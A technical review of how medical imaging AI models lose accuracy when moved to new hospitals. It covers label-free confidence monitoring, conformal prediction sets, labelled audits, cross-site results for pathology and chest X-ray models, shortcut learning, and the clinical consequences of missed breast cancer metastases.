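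The index moved in the right direction at both hospitals, but the size of the change was a poor guide to performance. A fall of 0.05 in the index means that the average prediction moved only 0.025 closer to 0.5, for example from 0.90 to 0.875. That is hard to reconcile with the histograms that Guan and Zhou describe, in which predictions at centre 1 collapse towards 0.5. The index also moved about twice as far at the hospital where nothing went wrong. To choose an alarm threshold, a hospital would need to know how much the index varies in normal use. Comparing the three reference hospitals would help show this, but Guan and Zhou pooled them.

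### How far to trust the index

The index has effectively been tested on only two hospitals, because each hospital's 20 batches are resampled from the same ten slides. An index that moved up or down at random would match the direction of the AUC change at both hospitals one time in four.

The index also can't detect a model that is confidently wrong. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 are equally far from 0.5, so the four confident predictions above give 0.85 whether they are all right or all wrong. No calculation on the outputs alone can separate the two cases, because only the labels differ. Self-learning makes this worse, because training a network to be more certain tends to raise the index even if accuracy has not improved.

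Confident errors may be most common on unfamiliar kinds of tumour. In *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2022) trained a network on the Dutch CAMELYON16 dataset and tested it on lymph-node slides from a Swedish centre. They used AUC to measure how well the model's uncertainty separated its wrong predictions from its right ones. When uncertainty was based only on how close one network's probability was to 0.5, the AUC was 0.798 on the Dutch slides and 0.779 on the Swedish ones. Averaging five networks raised these to 0.818 and 0.791.

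The change of cancer subtype harmed performance far more than the change of country, which had little effect. The network's AUC for finding tumour fell from 0.982 on ductal carcinoma, the most common type of breast cancer, to 0.899 on lobular carcinoma, which is rarer and harder to spot. At the threshold with the best accuracy, the five-network average flagged errors with an AUC of 0.784 on ductal patches but only 0.593 on lobular ones, not much better than chance. The model therefore made more errors on lobular cancer, and its confidence was less useful for detecting them. The exact figures are uncertain because the lobular patches came from only 14 tumour-bearing slides.

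The index also changes with the proportion of patches that contain tumour. Suppose a detector's index averages 0.60 on tumour patches and 0.90 on normal ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall index is 0.75. If only 5% of patches contain tumour, it is 0.885, although the detector has not changed. That rise of 0.135 is larger than any change Guan and Zhou measured. If a new stain then lowered the index by 0.06, the hospital would still see a net rise.

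Guan and Zhou avoided this effect by making every batch half tumour, which required the labels. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023) notes that WILDS also supplies about 600,000 unlabelled patches from the test hospital, heavily skewed towards normal tissue. Running the index on those patches would be a more realistic test.

A hospital can't correct for this by counting the patches its detector flags, because that number falls both when tumours become rarer and when the detector misses more of them. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, a network trained on the three WILDS training hospitals estimated that 33.9% of patches from the other two were tumour patches, when the true share was 50%.

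*Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) estimates how reliable a model's probabilities are when only the class frequencies have changed. Its Camelyon17 experiment changed the proportion of tumour patches by re-splitting the original training set, so the images came from the training hospitals. The method assumes that tumour patches and normal patches each look the same as before, which is not true when the stain changes.

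### From confidence to an accuracy estimate

Other methods turn confidence into an estimate of accuracy. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 label-free metrics. Several start from average confidence, the mean of the highest probability that the model gives each image. With two classes, Guan and Zhou's index equals twice the average confidence minus 1.

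The difference-of-confidence method corrects the accuracy measured at home by the change in average confidence:

estimated accuracy = home accuracy − (home confidence − new confidence)

By this formula, the index's fall of 0.05 to 0.06 at centre 1 corresponds to an accuracy loss of 2.5 to 3 percentage points. The real loss was probably much larger. If the scores of tumour and normal patches follow bell curves of equal spread, a fall in AUC from 0.94 to 0.71 (the upper limits calculated earlier for PathGen-CLIP) lowers the best possible accuracy from about 86% to 65%.

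Average thresholded confidence estimates accuracy from the share of predictions above a confidence cut-off. Suppose accuracy at the home hospital is 80%, and 80% of predictions there have a confidence above 0.75. If only 60% of predictions at the new hospital exceed 0.75, the method estimates an accuracy of 60% there. It assumes that confidence relates to correctness in the same way at both hospitals, but a different stain may change that relationship.

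Deng and colleagues add a second signal, how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes. A model that gives almost every image the same label may be confident but useless, as some vision-language models were on CAMELYON16 when Cheng and colleagues reworded the prompts. The nuclear norm combines the two signals. It puts the n patches' probabilities in a table P with n rows and two columns and adds up the table's singular values, which measure how far its rows extend in each independent direction:

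score = (sum of the singular values of P) / √(2n)

The score is 1 when predictions are fully confident and split evenly between tumour and normal. It is 0.71 when they are fully confident but all for the same class, and 0.50 when every predicted probability is 0.5. The score therefore falls when a model stops distinguishing the classes, even if it stays confident.

On Camelyon17, Deng and colleagues used label-free metrics to rank models by their accuracy at an unfamiliar hospital. Confidence metrics correlated only weakly with true accuracy, at about 0.05 to 0.32, while metrics that measured both confidence and the spread of predictions reached about 0.62 to 0.77. Choosing among candidate models is easier than judging one installed model, because a ranking can be right even if every estimated accuracy is too high.

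Benchmark data also make the nuclear norm look more reliable than it is, because half of the patches contain tumour. A perfect detector would score 1 on such a balanced set but 0.85 if only 5% of patches contained tumour, so a low score might only mean that most patients are healthy. Deng and colleagues found that metrics of this kind work under moderate class imbalance but can perform poorly when it is severe, as it is in sentinel nodes.

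### Prediction sets and their guarantee

A hospital could also ask the model for a set of labels instead of one. Conformal prediction builds each set so that it contains the true label at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The common version, split conformal prediction, needs a frozen model and a calibration set of labelled patches that the model was not trained on:

1. For each of the n calibration patches, the program calculates a score that is high when the true label looks unlikely, for example 1 minus the probability the model gave that label.
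2. It sorts the scores and takes the one at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
3. For a new patch, it includes every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 19 calibration patches, the threshold's position is 0.95 × 20 = 19, so the threshold is the highest score. If that score is 0.70, the prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30. A new patch with a tumour probability of 0.85 gets the set {tumour}, and one with 0.60 gets {tumour, normal}, because normal has a probability of 0.40.

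If the new patch comes from the same population as the 19 calibration patches, its score is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. It ranks highest one time in 20, so the set omits the true label at most 5% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a poor model produces larger sets. The assumption behind this argument is called exchangeability.

A change of hospital breaks that assumption. If a new stain pushes the tumour probability below 0.30 for 15% of tumour patches, the prediction sets omit the correct label for all of them. The program still reports a 95% guarantee, and nobody can detect the failure without labels.

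The guarantee also holds only on average over all patches. If 5% of patches contain tumour, the sets could omit "tumour" for every tumour patch and still contain the true label 95% of the time.

### Prediction sets at the test hospital

*Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, published in July 2026, tested prediction sets with a 95% coverage target on Camelyon17-WILDS, using four frozen zero-shot models. Calibration used patches from the source hospitals, and testing used 10,000 patches from the test hospital (centre 2), half of them tumour.

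The table compares split conformal prediction with the paper's own method, CALCoDe. For each patch, CALCoDe gives more weight to calibration patches with similar embeddings, and it defers patches to a person when they look too unlike the calibration data. Coverage is the share of prediction sets that contain the true label, and the worst-class column gives coverage for the class where it was lower. CALCoDe's coverage and set sizes exclude deferred patches.

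| Model | Accuracy | Split conformal: coverage | Worst class | Labels per set | CALCoDe: coverage | Worst class | Labels per set | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 62.1% | 94.5% | 90.2% | 1.72 | 98.1% | 96.2% | 1.75 | 17.7% |
| PubMedCLIP | 50.2% | 81.2% | 62.5% | 1.57 | 98.7% | 97.4% | 1.95 | 6.9% |
| CLIP | 42.6% | 89.2% | 81.0% | 1.80 | 98.6% | 97.3% | 1.97 | 2.6% |
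| MedSigLIP | 40.4% | 95.5% | 91.0% | 1.95 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 2.00 | 2.5% |

A prediction set that contains both labels is always correct but gives the pathologist no information. MedSigLIP, Google's medical vision-language model, reached the 95% coverage target this way, although its single best guess was right less than half the time. BiomedCLIP's sets contained about 1.7 of the two labels on average, so most of them were uninformative too.

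PubMedCLIP had the worst coverage with split conformal prediction, and its guarantee failed mainly in one class. Its sets covered 81.2% of patches on average but only 62.5% in the worse class. Because the classes were the same size, the sets must have covered almost every patch of the other class. The table doesn't show whether coverage was worse for tumour or normal tissue. PubMedCLIP's sets were also the smallest, at 1.57 labels, so a hospital that used set size as its warning sign would have judged this model the most decisive of the four.

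CALCoDe brought coverage above 95% for both classes with every model, but mostly by making the prediction sets larger. BiomedCLIP gave a single label for 20.9% of all patches, and 92.0% of those labels were right. PubMedCLIP gave a single label for 4.3% of patches (72.4% of them right), CLIP for 3.0% (61.2%) and MedSigLIP for 0.2% (11.5%). Two other methods did no better. One, which weights nearby calibration patches but omits most of CALCoDe's other steps, gave sets of 1.82 to 2.00 labels. The other, Conf-OT, uses the new hospital's unlabelled images to realign the scores, and returned both labels for every patch with all four models.

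These results are better evidence about weak zero-shot classifiers than about prediction sets in general. The table covers only the test hospital, so it doesn't show how much narrower the sets were at the source hospitals. A linear probe on UNI features classifies about 98% of the test hospital's patches correctly. It would need few two-label sets to reach 95% coverage, but the paper's experiments included no probes.

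The paper's main experiments calibrated the same four models on one collection of close-up skin-lesion images and tested them on two others. With BiomedCLIP, an existing method covered 96.4% of cases in one of the test collections but only 77.0% of actinic keratoses, a precancerous skin lesion. To protect such classes, CALCoDe finds them in held-out data and loosens their thresholds, a step left out of the Camelyon17 test. CALCoDe reached at least 95% coverage, overall and for the worst class, in all eight combinations of model and test collection. However, its prediction sets averaged 6.71 of seven possible labels in one collection and 4.99 of five in the other, and it deferred 13% and 32% of cases.

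### Recalibrating with local labels

Labelled patches from the new hospital restore the guarantee of average coverage, because calibration and test patches then come from the same population, but they don't ensure good coverage where the model is weakest. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) trained a network on centre 0 and applied it to a mixture of 90% patches from centre 0 and 10% from centre 2. They calibrated on 200 to 2,000 labelled patches from the mixture, with a coverage target of 90%.

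Every method reached 90% coverage on average, but standard conformal prediction fell well short of that on patches where the network was unreliable. If 90% of patches came from the familiar hospital, prediction sets could cover all of those and none from the new hospital, and still average 90%.

Zhou and colleagues use part of the labelled sample to train a second model that predicts whether the first is right. If the first model labels a patch as tumour and the second estimates a 70% chance that this is correct, the method assigns probabilities of 0.7 to tumour and 0.3 to normal. It then builds prediction sets from these probabilities, using the remaining labels for calibration. Coverage of the unreliable patches rose, and the sets stayed about as small as with the standard method. The method is weaker when labels are scarce, because the second model needs enough labelled errors to learn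 from.

### Auditing a labelled sample

Developers can use labelled images from their own hospital to look for a detector's weaknesses before it reaches a new one. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes a language-model agent that alters these images, for example in brightness, hue, sharpness or compression, and measures how much the detector's performance drops. An audit takes under ten minutes and costs less than half a dollar.

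On Camelyon17, four types of network lost 7% of their AUC on average at the held-out hospital. Retraining them with the changes the agent recommended recovered at most 15% of the lost accuracy, so simulated changes covered only part of the real difference between hospitals.

The direct way to measure a drop is to label a random sample of the new hospital's cases. Sensitivity is a proportion, so its standard error depends on the number of positive cases n and the sensitivity s:

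standard error = √(s(1 − s) / n)

With 200 positive cases and a sensitivity of 95%, the standard error of the sensitivity estimate is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) = 0.015, or about 1.5 percentage points. If the detector finds 190 of 200 tumours in an audit, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 97%. Four times as many positive cases would halve the standard error.

The number of cases needed depends on how small a drop the hospital wants to detect. The table assumes that sensitivity was 95% before the drop and that the hospital accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the drop.

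| True sensitivity now | Positive cases needed |
|---|---|
| 92% | about 380 |
| 90% | about 150 |
| 85% | about 45 |

An audit of this size can quickly reveal a collapse like PathGen-CLIP's at centre 1, but it would often miss a slow decline of two or three points.

These numbers are counts of independent cases, which in practice means patients. Suppose 200 tumour patches come from ten slides, 20 from each, and the correlation between patches from one slide is 0.1. The earlier formula for clustered samples then gives 200 / (1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 69 independent patches, and the standard error rises to 2.6 points.

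Positive slides are scarce. If one slide in five contains tumour, finding 200 positive slides means labelling about 1,000. Checking only the slides that the detector flags would be quicker, but it can't measure sensitivity, because the missed tumours are all on unflagged slides. Small deposits also need to be counted separately, because macrometastases can make up most of the total.

A hospital can get slide labels with little extra work by running the detector silently, without showing its results to pathologists. The pathologists report as usual, uninfluenced by the detector, and the hospital later compares their reports with the detector's results. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* describes this approach for CathEF, a model that estimates the heart's pumping function from X-ray images of its arteries. The Montreal Heart Institute ran CathEF silently,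 then showed its results to clinicians, and then moved to monitored use. Regulators increasingly expect monitoring, but this comparison is hardest once the detector is in use, because clinicians then know its answer before they give theirs.

A small labelled sample goes further when a hospital combines it with the model's predictions on unlabelled cases. Prediction-powered inference, the method behind *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, does this by correcting the average prediction with the average error on the labelled cases:

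estimate = average prediction on unlabelled cases + average of (true label − prediction) on labelled cases

In the Camelyon17 example, the average prediction was 0.339 and the true share of tumour patches was 0.500. If the model's predictions on the labelled patches are also 0.161 too low on average, the corrected estimate is 0.339 + 0.161 = 0.500. As long as the labelled patches are a random sample of the same population, the estimate is right on average even if the model is poor, and a better model makes it more precise.

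With 100 labelled patches, an improved version that also adapts the model to the new hospital cut the mean squared error by 28% compared with using the labels alone, which would have needed about 139 labels to match it. The basic version did worse than the labels alone at several sample sizes. These experiments estimated how common tumour was, but the same correction could in principle estimate a detector's accuracy.

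## Other organs and other kinds of medical image

Studies of other tissues and of chest X-rays mostly find, as on Camelyon17, that networks without medical pre-training lose much of their accuracy at a new hospital and that zero-shot scores vary widely. Classifiers trained on frozen features did well on Camelyon17 but less consistently elsewhere, and in prostate cancer some fell to chance level at a new hospital.

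### Prostate biopsies in Nijmegen and Stockholm

Pathologists grade a prostate biopsy 0 if it contains no tumour and from 1 to 5 if it does, with higher grades for tumours whose glands have lost more of their normal structure. In *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts*, Gustafsson and Rantalainen (2024) trained grading models on slides from Radboud, one of the Camelyon hospitals, and tested them on slides from the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm. The two sites use different scanners and laboratory procedures.

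They kept the encoders frozen and compared three ways of turning a slide's patch embeddings into a grade. The first uses an attention network that learns a weight for each patch, then passes the weighted average of the embeddings to a linear layer. The second weights all patches equally and trains a small network on the average. The third, a nearest-neighbour method, needs no training and assigns the most common grade among the five training slides with the closest average embeddings.

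The table gives weighted kappa, where 0 is chance. The ResNet-50 encoder learned from everyday photographs.

| Encoder and method | Radboud | Karolinska | Karolinska, equal numbers of each grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI, attention | 0.853 | 0.247 | 0.459 |
| UNI, equal average | 0.846 | 0.489 | 0.516 |
| UNI, nearest neighbours | 0.747 | 0.214 | 0.283 |
| CONCH, attention | 0.818 | 0.024 | 0.206 |
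| CONCH, equal average | 0.743 | 0.026 | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50, attention | 0.726 | 0.185 | 0.380 |

UNI's near-perfect probe score on Camelyon17-WILDS did not predict a drop this large. Part of the drop comes from the mix of grades, because low grades dominate at Karolinska but not at Radboud. Even with equal numbers of each grade in both training and testing (last column), UNI's best score is still far below its score at Radboud.

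The encoders still captured the information needed for grading. When Gustafsson and Rantalainen replaced a small share of the 4,000 training slides with Karolinska slides, the score at Karolinska rose close to that of a model trained only on Karolinska slides. The encoder stayed frozen, so the classifier on top must have caused much of the failure. Adding more Radboud slides improved the score at Radboud but tended to lower it at Karolinska. Pathologists at the two sites may also assign grades differently, and training on local labels would correct for that too.

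CONCH did worse than UNI at Karolinska, although its robustness index on the Camelyon slides is much higher. A high index on one tissue therefore does not reliably predict transfer on another. Both encoders predate the robustness fine-tuning of 2026, which might narrow the gap.

The Radboud scores are probably somewhat too high. The 10,616 slides came from 2,113 patients, and the public data don't link slides to patients, so a random split can put the same man's biopsies in both the training and test sets.

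*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* measures how much accuracy falls on a new slide from the same hospital. Its 2,770 patches come from nine Radboud slides, each from a different patient, and a nearest-neighbour classifier sorts them into benign tissue and three tumour patterns. Across seven pathology models, accuracy was 72% to 80% when the training patches came from the same slide as the test patches, and 47% to 60% when they came from the other eight slides. Part of this gap comes from the benchmark's design, because only one slide contains the most aggressive pattern, in 58 of its 213 patches. A classifier trained on the other slides must get all 58 wrong, which lowers the average accuracy across the nine slides by three points.

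### Skin tumours and sarcomas

Meseguer, del Amorr and Naranjo (2025), in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, compared eight encoders on 621 slides of six types of skin tumour. The slides came from hospitals in Valencia and Granada, which use different makes of scanner. To measure how far each encoder separates the hospitals, they placed every slide on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings and calculated a silhouette score:

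silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a slide's average distance to slides from its own hospital, and b is its average distance to slides from the other hospital. The average over all slides is near 0 if the hospitals overlap and near 1 if they form separate clusters. It was 0.69 for PLIP, 0.60 for UNI and 0.03 for KEEP.

Encoders that separated the hospitals less tended to classify tumours better, but this trend depends heavily on PLIP. With an attention network on top of each encoder, the silhouette score accounts for 35% of the variation in balanced accuracy among the eight, but only about 9% without PLIP. UNI and KEEP reached almost the same balanced accuracy, 80.8% and 81.8%, despite their very different silhouette scores. Both hospitals supplied training slides, so the network could learn to discount the difference between them. The study therefore doesn't measure accuracy at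 a hospital absent from the training data.

The sarcoma study by Chai and colleagues does test models on slides from unfamiliar laboratories. Besides UNI-v2, they tested TITAN, which computes one embedding for a whole slide. TITAN's score fell from 93.2% to 86.9% on the outside collection, Virchow's from 92.1% to 85.9%, and CONCH-v1.5's from 91.1% to 73.7%. The home laboratory had stained about a tenth of the outside slides, so these figures slightly understate the drop at unfamiliar laboratories.

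Adding 121 slides from the outside collection to the 835 training slides significantly improved UNI-v2 and CONCH-v1.5, but not TITAN or Virchow. The test slides also came from that outside collection, so the gain shows the value of local examples, not of variety in general. The Karolinska experiment has the same limitation.

Chai and colleagues also varied the stain while keeping the tissue the same. For each of the 14 diagnoses, they cut neighbouring sections from one tissue block, had 30 other laboratories stain one each, and scanned the stained sections on three machines. The images' colour measurements clustered mostly by scanner rather than by laboratory. UNI-v2's embeddings also formed subgroups by scanner within each diagnosis, while TITAN's hardly did.

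In a separate experiment on how scanners affect accuracy, Chai and colleagues scanned the same slides on the three machines, trained a classifier on each set of scans and tested all three classifiers on images from the Aperio scanner. CONCH-v1.5 and Virchow were less accurate when the training scans came from another machine, but the accuracy of TITAN and UNI-v2 stayed high. Chai and colleagues call scanners a dominant source of lost performance. However, accuracy fell in the 74-laboratory test even with a single make of scanner, and the 30-laboratory experiment had only one tumour per diagnosis and didn't measure accuracy. It is still unclear whether stain or scanner matters more.

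### Colorectal tissue, zero-shot and with a probe

Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, tested PLIP and QuiltNet zero-shot and with linear probes on patches of nine colorectal tissue types. Zero-shot, PLIP scored 49.7% on the source collection and 53.8% on an external one, and QuiltNet scored 52.7% and 50.3%. Linear probes trained on about 20,000 source patches scored 94.7% for PLIP and 95.4% for QuiltNet on the external collection. Both models gained more than 40 points over zero-shot there, which is more than QuiltNet gained on PatchCamelyon.

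Going from the source collection to the external one is a weak test of hospital shift. The source slides came from Heidelberg and Mannheim, and the external ones from other patients whose tissue was also banked in Heidelberg. Both collections were already stain-normalised. The tissue mix also differs, with fat making up 10% of the source patches and 19% of the external ones, which could explain changes of a few points in zero-shot accuracy. The probes' source scores don't help measure the shift either, because their validation patches come from the same slides as their training patches.

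Sinhal and colleagues also tested MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3 model that answers in words. Its accuracy was 40.6% on the source collection and 35.2% on the external one. It stated the same confidence for 96% of patches, whether or not its answer was right, so a hospital would learn almost nothing about a drop in performance by monitoring that confidence.

### Chest X-rays at outside hospitals

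Chest X-rays have no stain, but machines, patients and patient positioning all vary between hospitals. *RadPRISM* (2026) reports a zero-shot AUC of 0.861, averaged over findings, on images from Stanford, which supplied none of the model's training data. AUC ranged from 0.973 for a collapsed lung to 0.767 for fractures. In *Enhancing zero-shot learning in medical imaging* (2025), the older model CheXzero, pre-trained on X-rays and reports from a Boston hospital, averaged 0.677 on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC for "No Finding" was 0.277, so it usually ranked abnormal images as more normal than normal ones. The two averages cover different findings and images, so they don't show which model is better.

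A difference between collections can also come from the patients without the disease. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026) tested zero-shot models on tuberculosis in four collections. The table gives the AUC for two of the models, MedSigLIP and the chest X-ray model CheXficient, with the non-tuberculosis images split by type.

| Collection | Images without tuberculosis | MedSigLIP | CheXficient |
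|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery, United States | Normal | 0.976 | 0.969 |
| Shenzhen, China | Normal | 0.907 | 0.950 |
| TBX11K | Healthy | 0.953 | 0.865 |
| TBX11K | Sick, other conditions | 0.647 | 0.725 |
| VinDr-CXR, Vietnam | No finding | 0.918 | 0.945 |
| VinDr-CXR, Vietnam | Pneumonia | 0.331 | 0.466 |

Against healthy patients, MedSigLIP's AUC varied by only 0.07 across the four collections. Within TBX11K, replacing healthy patients with sick ones lowered it by 0.31, although the tuberculosis images stayed the same. Its AUC was 0.800 on the whole TBX11K validation set and 0.976 at Montgomery, but most of that difference comes from the comparison group rather than the hospital. CheXficient's scores on the Vietnamese images need extra caution because its pre-training data included that collection.

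Thresholds transferred less well than rankings. Akhtar and colleagues set each of four models' thresholds to detect 95% of tuberculosis cases in the TBX11K training images, then applied them unchanged to four other datasets. Sensitivity stayed at 95% or above in only 4 of 16 tests, and in two of those four, a general-purpose model reached 95% by flagging nearly every image. Even without a shift, about half of such tests would fall slightly below 95% by chance, so the size of the shortfall is more informative than the number of tests below 95%. MedSigLIP detected 87.2% of cases in the Shenzhen dataset (95% interval 83.0% to 92.6%), a shortfall too large to be explained by chance.

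Like the 2021 Camelyon17 baselines, a ResNet-50 trained on TBX11K labels performed much worse at outside sites. Its AUC was 0.999 on TBX11K validation images and 0.629 at both Shenzhen and Montgomery, where the task should have been easier because the comparison patients were all healthy. Across five random seeds, the standard deviation of the AUC was 0.001 on TBX11K and 0.075 at Shenzhen. Zero-shot MedSigLIP scored far higher at both outside sites, so training on labels from one source can give worse results at other sites than using no labels.

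*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found similar failures among networks trained on one public collection and tested on another. Their F1 scores fell much more than their AUC, and the size of the drop depended more on the pair of collections than on the type of network.

Linear probes on chest X-ray features have done better. Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, trained probes on NIH images and tested them on images from Stanford. The AUC was 0.82 with a small network pre-trained on everyday photographs and 0.87 with the same network pre-trained without labels on chest X-rays. The paper gives no matching score on NIH images, so the size of any drop is unknown.

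A change of patients can also reverse the usual benefit of fine-tuning. In *From Adults to Children* (2026), MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP did well on children's X-rays with a linear probe but got worse as more of their weights were fine-tuned. The AUC of BioViL-T, another medical vision-language model, rose from 0.39 with a probe to 0.68 with full fine-tuning. RAD-DINO, an image-only model trained on chest X-rays, stayed near 0.80 with every method.

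### Chest drains in MedCLIP's layers

Doctors treat many collapsed lungs by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung therefore often show a drain too, and a classifier can score well by detecting the drain. A classifier that does this would miss untreated patients, who have no drain yet and most need a diagnosis.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, looked for signs of this shortcut in MedCLIP. They froze its image network and attached 17 linear probes, one after each of its 16 building blocks and one at the final output. For each probe they measured confidence, the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5.

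On the NIH images, confidence stayed low until block 13. It then rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for images with a collapsed lung but stayed below 0.25 for the others. Among images without a collapsed lung, those with a drain had higher confidence than those without one. Pedersen and colleagues interpret the late rise as a sign of the drain shortcut, because in earlier experiments small artificial marks also affected late layers, while noise spread over the whole image affected early ones. But confidence also rose for collapsed lungs without a drain, so part of the rise could reflect the disease.

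The evidence for a scanner shortcut is weaker. On PadChest, a Spanish collection, confidence in the collapsed-lung task jumped at block 3, as it had with artificial noise, but one of the two scanners supplied only four positive test images, and its images also have a letter R in the corner.

The final probes had AUCs of 0.839 to 0.905, but all of them were overconfident. Drains don't clearly explain the overconfidence, since calibration on the NIH images was slightly better for patients with drains. The AUC was also similar with a drain (0.840) and without one (0.812). The drain labels are unreliable. An algorithm labelled drains in the images without a collapsed lung, and three of the five that Pedersen and colleagues checked by eye showed a drain despite being labelled as having none. They trained and tested each probe on the same collection, so the study shows how a shortcut might arise,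 but not how much accuracy the probes would lose at another hospital.

### Artificial corruption and real hospital shift

Developers often test robustness by damaging clean images on purpose. Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, applied seven changes, including noise, blur, brightness and pixelation, at five strengths each. They used five kinds of image: blood cells, mammograms, chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and cross-sectional scans of it. The five vision-language models they tested lost a lot of accuracy. Their score for each type of corruption adds up a model's error rates over the five strengths and compares the total with CLIP's:

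corruption error = (sum of the model's errors) / (sum of CLIP's errors)

A lower score counts as more robust, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy a model lost. Suppose CLIP is wrong on 60% of images at every blur strength. Model A goes from 10% errors on clean images to 30% on blurred ones and scores 0.5, while model B goes from 35% to 36% and scores 0.6. Model A looks more robust, although its error rate rose by 20 points and model B's rose by only one.

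Artificially corrupting images keeps the patients and labels the same, so it can show that a particular change causes an error and how strong the change must be. It can't reproduce differences in the patients, or differences that nobody thought to simulate. Blurring images, for example, would not have revealed that MedSigLIP confuses pneumonia with tuberculosis. Retraining with simulated changes also recovered little of the lost accuracy on Camelyon17.

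Tests at a real second hospital include all of these differences at once, so they can't easily separate the causes. Rescanning the same slide, or having several laboratories stain neighbouring sections, falls between corruption tests and second-hospital tests because the change is real but the tissue is nearly identical. Failing a corruption test is a good reason to distrust a model, but passing one is weak evidence that it will work at another hospital.

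### Scores across sites

The table collects the main results. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the tasks and measures differ. Where only one score appears, it is the result at the target site.

| Task and measure | Model | Use | Source site | Target site | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate grade, kappa | UNI | Attention network on frozen features | Radboud | Karolinska | 0.853 → 0.247 |
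| Prostate grade, kappa | CONCH | Attention network on frozen features | Radboud | Karolinska | 0.818 → 0.024 |
| Prostate tumour pattern, accuracy | UNI | Nearest neighbours | Same Radboud slide | Other Radboud slides | 76.7% → 51.9% |
| Skin tumour type, balanced accuracy | Virchow2 | Attention network on frozen features | Valencia and Granada | Same two hospitals | 86.8%, no change of site |
| Sarcoma type, accuracy | TITAN | Linear classifier on slide embeddings | One London hospital | 74 laboratories | 93.2% → 86.9% |
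| Sarcoma type, accuracy | CONCH-v1.5 | Attention network on frozen features | One London hospital | 74 laboratories | 91.1% → 73.7% |
| Colorectal tissue, accuracy | PLIP | Zero-shot | Heidelberg and Mannheim | Heidelberg, other patients | 49.7% → 53.8% |
| Colorectal tissue, accuracy | PLIP | Linear probe | Heidelberg and Mannheim | Heidelberg, other patients | 94.7% |
| Colorectal tissue, accuracy | QuiltNet | Zero-shot | Heidelberg and Mannheim | Heidelberg, other patients | 52.7% → 50.3% |
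| Colorectal tissue, accuracy | QuiltNet | Linear probe | Heidelberg and Mannheim | Heidelberg, other patients | 95.4% |
| Chest X-ray findings, AUC | CheXzero | Zero-shot | Boston | NIH | 0.677 |
| Chest X-ray findings, AUC | RadPRISM | Zero-shot | Its training institution | Stanford | 0.861 |
| Tuberculosis against healthy, AUC | MedSigLIP | Zero-shot | None | Four collections | 0.907 to 0.976 |
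| Tuberculosis, AUC | ResNet-50 | Full training on labels | TBX11K | Shenzhen | 0.999 → 0.629 |
| Collapsed lung, AUC | MedCLIP | Linear probe | NIH | NIH | 0.839, no change of site |

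## What an unnoticed drop means for patients, and who must look for it

A tumour detector's error harms a patient only if the pathologist misses it and the error in the report then changes the treatment. In many laboratories, a second stain gives another chance to catch the error. How much either safeguard helps depends on how the laboratory uses the software, and the law lets the hospital decide much of that.

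### From missed patches to a missed treatment

A metastasis usually covers many patches, so missing one rarely matters. If the software misses so many that it outlines only part of the metastasis, the measured width may fall below 2 mm, and a macrometastasis may go into the report as a micrometastasis. If the software outlines none of it and nobody else finds it, the report will list a node with cancer as clear.

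The consequences of missing a tumour deposit depend on its size and on whether the patient had drug treatment before surgery. According to *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024), patients who had no drug treatment before surgery generally need further treatment afterwards if they have a micrometastasis or macrometastasis, but not if they have only isolated tumour cells. In patients who did have drug treatment before surgery, even isolated cells count as residual disease and can change the treatment plan. A patient whose metastasis goes unreported may miss drugs or radiotherapy that would have lowered the risk of the cancer returning, though some would receive the same treatment anyway because of the features of the breast tumour itself.

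When accuracy drops, the software is likely to miss small deposits first. Suppose a new stain makes it miss, at random, half of all tumour areas 0.2 mm wide. It would miss a deposit made of one such area half the time and a deposit of three areas one time in eight, but it would almost never miss all 100 or so areas of a deposit 2 mm wide. Real errors are less random, because software that misses an unfamiliar-looking tumour in one area will probably miss it in the next. The software can therefore miss a large deposit too, though a pathologist is more likely to see a large one unaided.

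An average over hospitals can hide a drop at one of them. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* reports an AUC of 0.870 on 1,484 outside slide images for a model that predicts a lung-cancer biomarker. At one hospital the AUC was 0.772, though that score is uncertain because the hospital supplied only 95 slides. More than half of the images came from a single health system, which scanned many of its slides on three machines, so the overall figure mostly describes that system.

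### False alarms when tumour is rare

The share of alarms that are right depends on the sensitivity s, the specificity c and the share of patches that contain tumour, π:

share of alarms that are right = sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π))

The table applies this to 10,000 patches and a detector with 98% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

| Patches with tumour | True alarms | False alarms | Tumour patches missed | Alarms that are right |
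|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,900 | 100 | 100 | 98% |
| 10% | 980 | 180 | 20 | 84% |
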